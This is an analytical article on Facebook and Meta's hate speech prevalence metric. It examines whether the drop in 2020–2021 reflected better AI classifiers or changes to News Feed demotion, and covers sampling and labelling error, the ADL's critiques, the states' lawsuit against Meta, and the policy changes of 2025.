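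Rosen isn't to blame for all of this, since he had explained the limits of the figure to reporters that same month. But his sentence about AI effectiveness made the mistake easy to make, and he was still using it in May 2020. By then an engineer at his company had estimated that Facebook was acting on about 2% of hate speech. None of the published documents shows that Rosen had read the engineer's note, but he knew of the under-5% estimate by December 2020, when he disputed it. Two months later, Schroepfer was still presenting the rise to 97% as a measure of how fast the technology had improved.

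## Does the fall in prevalence show that the AI improved?

The fall in prevalence is good evidence that people on Facebook were seeing less of what the company counted as hate speech. It is weaker evidence that the AI had become better at recognizing hate speech, because Facebook could have achieved much of the same result by using its existing classifiers to find suspicious posts and showing those posts to fewer people.

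In October 2021, Rosen replied to the reports about the removal share by arguing that prevalence was the most important measure, because it reflects how much hate speech people still see after Facebook has used all its tools, including demotion. He said Facebook judged its own work by it too. He wrote that prevalence had dropped to 0.05%, "down by almost 50% in the last three quarters". He wasn't exaggerating the drop, since the rounded figures imply a fall of 50% to 55% from the summer of 2020.

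### How Facebook estimates prevalence

Facebook samples views of content, and reviewers decide which of the sampled items break the hate speech rules. Prevalence is the share of sampled views that reviewers label as hate speech. Because Facebook samples views, a post that a million people saw is far more likely to turn up than one that ten people saw. Kantor explained that the company sends the samples to reviewers in different languages and regions, because an insult in one place may be harmless in another.

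If reviewers label 100,000 views and find 105 of hate speech, the estimated prevalence is 0.105%. Chance alone could move that count by 20 in either direction, so a sample of this size couldn't distinguish 0.10% from 0.11%. A simple random sample would need about 1.6 million views to give a 95% confidence interval as narrow as 0.10% to 0.11%. But a drop from 105 to 50 between two samples of 100,000 would be far too large to attribute to chance, so sampling error isn't a plausible explanation for the fall.

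The sample used to estimate prevalence includes posts that no software flagged and no user reported, which the proactive rate leaves out. Prevalence is also harder to manipulate. Discouraging user reports can raise the proactive rate, but it tends to increase the prevalence of hate speech.

### What else can move the number

Labelling errors can greatly distort prevalence estimates for something as rare as hate speech. Suppose a sample of a million views contains 500 views of hate speech. Reviewers recognize 400 of them but also mislabel one in every 2,000 harmless views, adding about 500 false alarms. They would report a prevalence of 0.09% instead of the true 0.05%. If better reviewer training then halved the false alarms, the reported prevalence would fall to 0.065%, even though people were seeing as much hate speech as before.

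Something similar happened to another of the company's figures in late 2025, when the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. So labelling changes alone can move a published figure by about half. The published ranges don't rule out a similar effect on the hate speech figures in 2020 and 2021, though the Instagram case doesn't show that there was one.

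Kantor's November 2020 post lists several additions to the hate speech policy, including a ban on Holocaust denial. These additions should raise prevalence, which makes the later fall a little more impressive.

Prevalence can also fall because people view more harmless content. If total views grow by 25% and views of hate speech stay the same, prevalence drops by a fifth. But total views would have had to double within nine months to halve prevalence this way, which isn't plausible for a service that 1.82 billion people already used every day.

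News events can also affect prevalence. When the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15%–0.16% to 0.20%–0.21% in the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributed the rise to "real world events". Calmer politics might likewise explain some of the fall in hate speech during 2021. But it probably doesn't explain the sharpest drop, which came in the last quarter of 2020, when the United States held a presidential election.

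Prevalence also doesn't account for harmless posts that Facebook removes or demotes by mistake, so a company could lower it by being less careful. There is a small hint of this in 2020. The number of posts that Facebook acted on as hate speech and then restored without an appeal rose from 59,100 in the first quarter to 232,400 in the third, or from about 0.6% to 1.1% of the pieces it acted on. These are only the mistakes Facebook noticed, at a time when it was offering fewer appeals.

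### News Feed changes or better AI?

Rosen gave two explanations for the fall. In February 2021, he wrote that the improvement was "mainly due to changes we made to reduce problematic content in News Feed". In October, he attributed "a significant portion of the drop" to improved and expanded AI systems. The February statement covered only the last quarter of 2020, but that quarter accounts for more than half of the total fall.

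The explanations are compatible because News Feed relies on classifiers. According to Rosen's February post, Facebook ranks each post partly by how likely it is to break the rules. It combines that score with feedback from surveys and from users hiding or reporting posts. A change to News Feed can therefore involve AI even if the AI hasn't improved.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Hateful posts would get 100,000 views if Facebook did nothing, and the classifier recognizes the posts responsible for 50,000 of those. Facebook demotes these posts enough to cut their views by 40%, which leaves 80,000 views of hate speech in total. It could then improve matters in either of two ways:

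- It keeps the same classifier but demotes harder, cutting the views of suspected posts by 80%. Views of hate speech fall to 60,000.
- It keeps the same demotion but trains a better classifier, which recognizes posts responsible for 75,000 of the views. Views of hate speech fall to 70,000.

In this example, the harsher demotion reduces prevalence more than the better classifier does, but only the better classifier improves detection. Facebook could also give more weight to surveys and user reports, which would lower prevalence without changing the classifier's scores.

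The other figures Facebook announced in February 2021 point towards a general change in ranking. Three quite different kinds of content became rarer in the same quarter, and by similar proportions:

| Content | Jul–Sep 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.10%–0.11% | 0.07%–0.08% | 29% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.07% | 0.05% | 29% |
| Adult nudity | 0.05%–0.06% | 0.03%–0.04% | 36% |

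Better understanding of hateful language wouldn't make nudity rarer, but a change in how News Feed treats all suspicious posts could easily affect all three. The percentages are rough because they come from rounded figures, and separate improvements might have coincided. Still, a shared cause is the simpler explanation, and it's the one Rosen gave at the time.

Deleting posts probably contributed little. According to Wired, an internal presentation from April 2020 estimated that removals made the prevalence of hate speech only about 1% lower than it would have been if Facebook had deleted none of it. The presentation predates the fall, and the amount of hate speech Facebook acted on roughly tripled between the first quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021. If each removal prevented as many views as before, the effect would still have grown only to about 3%. Removals could explain why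 prevalence halved only if Facebook had become far better at targeting widely viewed posts.

If removals did so little, Rosen's case depends heavily on demotion, which Facebook gave outsiders almost no way to check. When reporters asked in October 2021 what percentage of hate speech it demoted, the company declined to answer, according to the Daily Maverick. Rosen also didn't say how large the "significant portion" due to AI was. Facebook could have measured it by running the old and new classifiers on separate groups of users, under the same ranking rules, and comparing how much hate speech each group saw.

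### Billions of views, unevenly spread

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate, objected to the measure the day after Facebook introduced it. In *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020), the ADL assumed that a regular user views 5,000 pieces of content a week. At a prevalence of 0.10% to 0.11%, that user would see about five pieces of hate speech a week and more than 250 a year. The ADL multiplied the weekly figure by Facebook's number of daily users to get up to 10 billion views of hate speech a week, or 520 billion a year.

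The arithmetic is right, but Facebook hadn't confirmed the figure of 5,000, and the totals are so high mainly because Facebook is so large. On the same assumption, even after the fall Rosen announced, people would have been seeing more than four billion pieces of hate speech a week. So the watchdog Media Matters could easily answer his October post with examples of apparent hate speech on the site. Such examples show that the problem was still large, but not whether it was shrinking.

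The ADL's other objection is stronger. It pointed out that Facebook tailors what each person sees, so people who already look for hateful material may get much more of it than the average suggests. Facebook replied that prevalence gives a broad view of overall levels and that nobody should use it to make assumptions about the average user's experience (Abril, 2020, *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says*). This is a fair answer to the calculation of five pieces a week, but with it Facebook concedes the ADL's point about uneven exposure.

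The global average can hide changes in individual countries in the same way. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of all views on Facebook, and one in 100 views there is of hate speech. If that doubles to two in 100, global prevalence rises only from 0.05% to 0.06%. A small improvement in a few large countries would cancel out that rise. This matters because Facebook's detection was weakest in some of the places where hate speech was most dangerous, such as Afghanistan.

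The ADL asked Facebook to publish prevalence for each targeted group, so that readers could see how much hate speech was, for example, anti-Muslim or antisemitic. It also wanted to know how many posts users were reporting. Facebook was still more open about prevalence than its rivals. NDTV noted at the time that Twitter and YouTube published no comparable figures.

### What outsiders checked

Rosen's October post cites two outside checks. One was an assessment by experts in measurement and statistics, who reported in 2019. Rosen says they "broadly agreed with our approach" and recommended improvements. Their agreement supports prevalence as a method, but they finished more than a year before Facebook published any prevalence figure for hate speech, so they can't have checked the fall in prevalence.

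The other was the Ernst & Young audit, which Facebook had promised but not yet received. It covered only the last quarter of 2021, after the fall Rosen was describing, and it provided no assurance about the labelling. The audit makes a simple miscalculation less likely, but it doesn't show whether reviewers applied the same standard throughout the period.

### The states' lawsuit

A group of US states also challenged Meta's prevalence figures in a 2023 lawsuit over harm to children and teenagers. A version of their complaint unsealed that year alleged that the figures understated the harm users described in internal surveys. In a December 2025 filing quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), the states accused Meta of promoting its prevalence metric while "suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view".

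A survey and a prevalence figure can differ widely without either being wrong. At 0.05%, someone who views 5,000 pieces of content a week would see two or three pieces of hate speech. Most users could truthfully report in a survey that they had seen hate speech in the past week. They might also count as hate speech some content that Facebook's rules allow. The states' better argument was about the impression Meta gave, since "0.05% of views" sounds as if hardly anyone ever sees hate speech.

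No jury decided whether that impression was deceptive, because Meta settled on August 26, 2026, eight days into the trial. It agreed to pay $17 billion and adopt child-safety measures, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The deal still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It would bar Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. The case centred on young users, so even a verdict might have resolved little about hate speech.

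### Prevalence since 2021

Hate speech prevalence kept falling for a time after Rosen's post. The Press Herald reported that Facebook spokesman Andy Stone put it at 0.03% in late 2021, roughly 70% below the first published figure.

In January 2025, Meta cut back proactive enforcement and rewrote its hate speech policy, now called hateful conduct, to permit some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta then removed significantly fewer Facebook posts for hateful content, Engadget reported. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes, though some reduction was likely once the company removed fewer posts.

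The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), an article about threats against US lawmakers. Meta has also denied that the new policies fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

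Meta and its critics could both be right, because abuse of politicians can multiply without much effect on a worldwide average, and Meta counts only what its narrower rules still forbid. In its latest enforcement report, which covers the first half of 2026, Meta says prevalence held steady except for nudity and violent content. That implies little change for hateful conduct, though the overview gives no figure for it.

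A steady figure since 2025 can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series, because the rules changed. Suppose that 30 of every 100,000 views were of hate speech under the old rules, and that the new rules permit the posts seen in ten of those views. If weaker enforcement then lets the other 20 views grow to 30, Meta would still report 0.03%, but prevalence under the old rules would be at least 0.04%. Meta could measure the rule change's effect on its figures by having reviewers label the same sample under both sets of rules.

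Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same kinds of hateful posts as the AI that enforces the rules, prevalence will look lower than it is.
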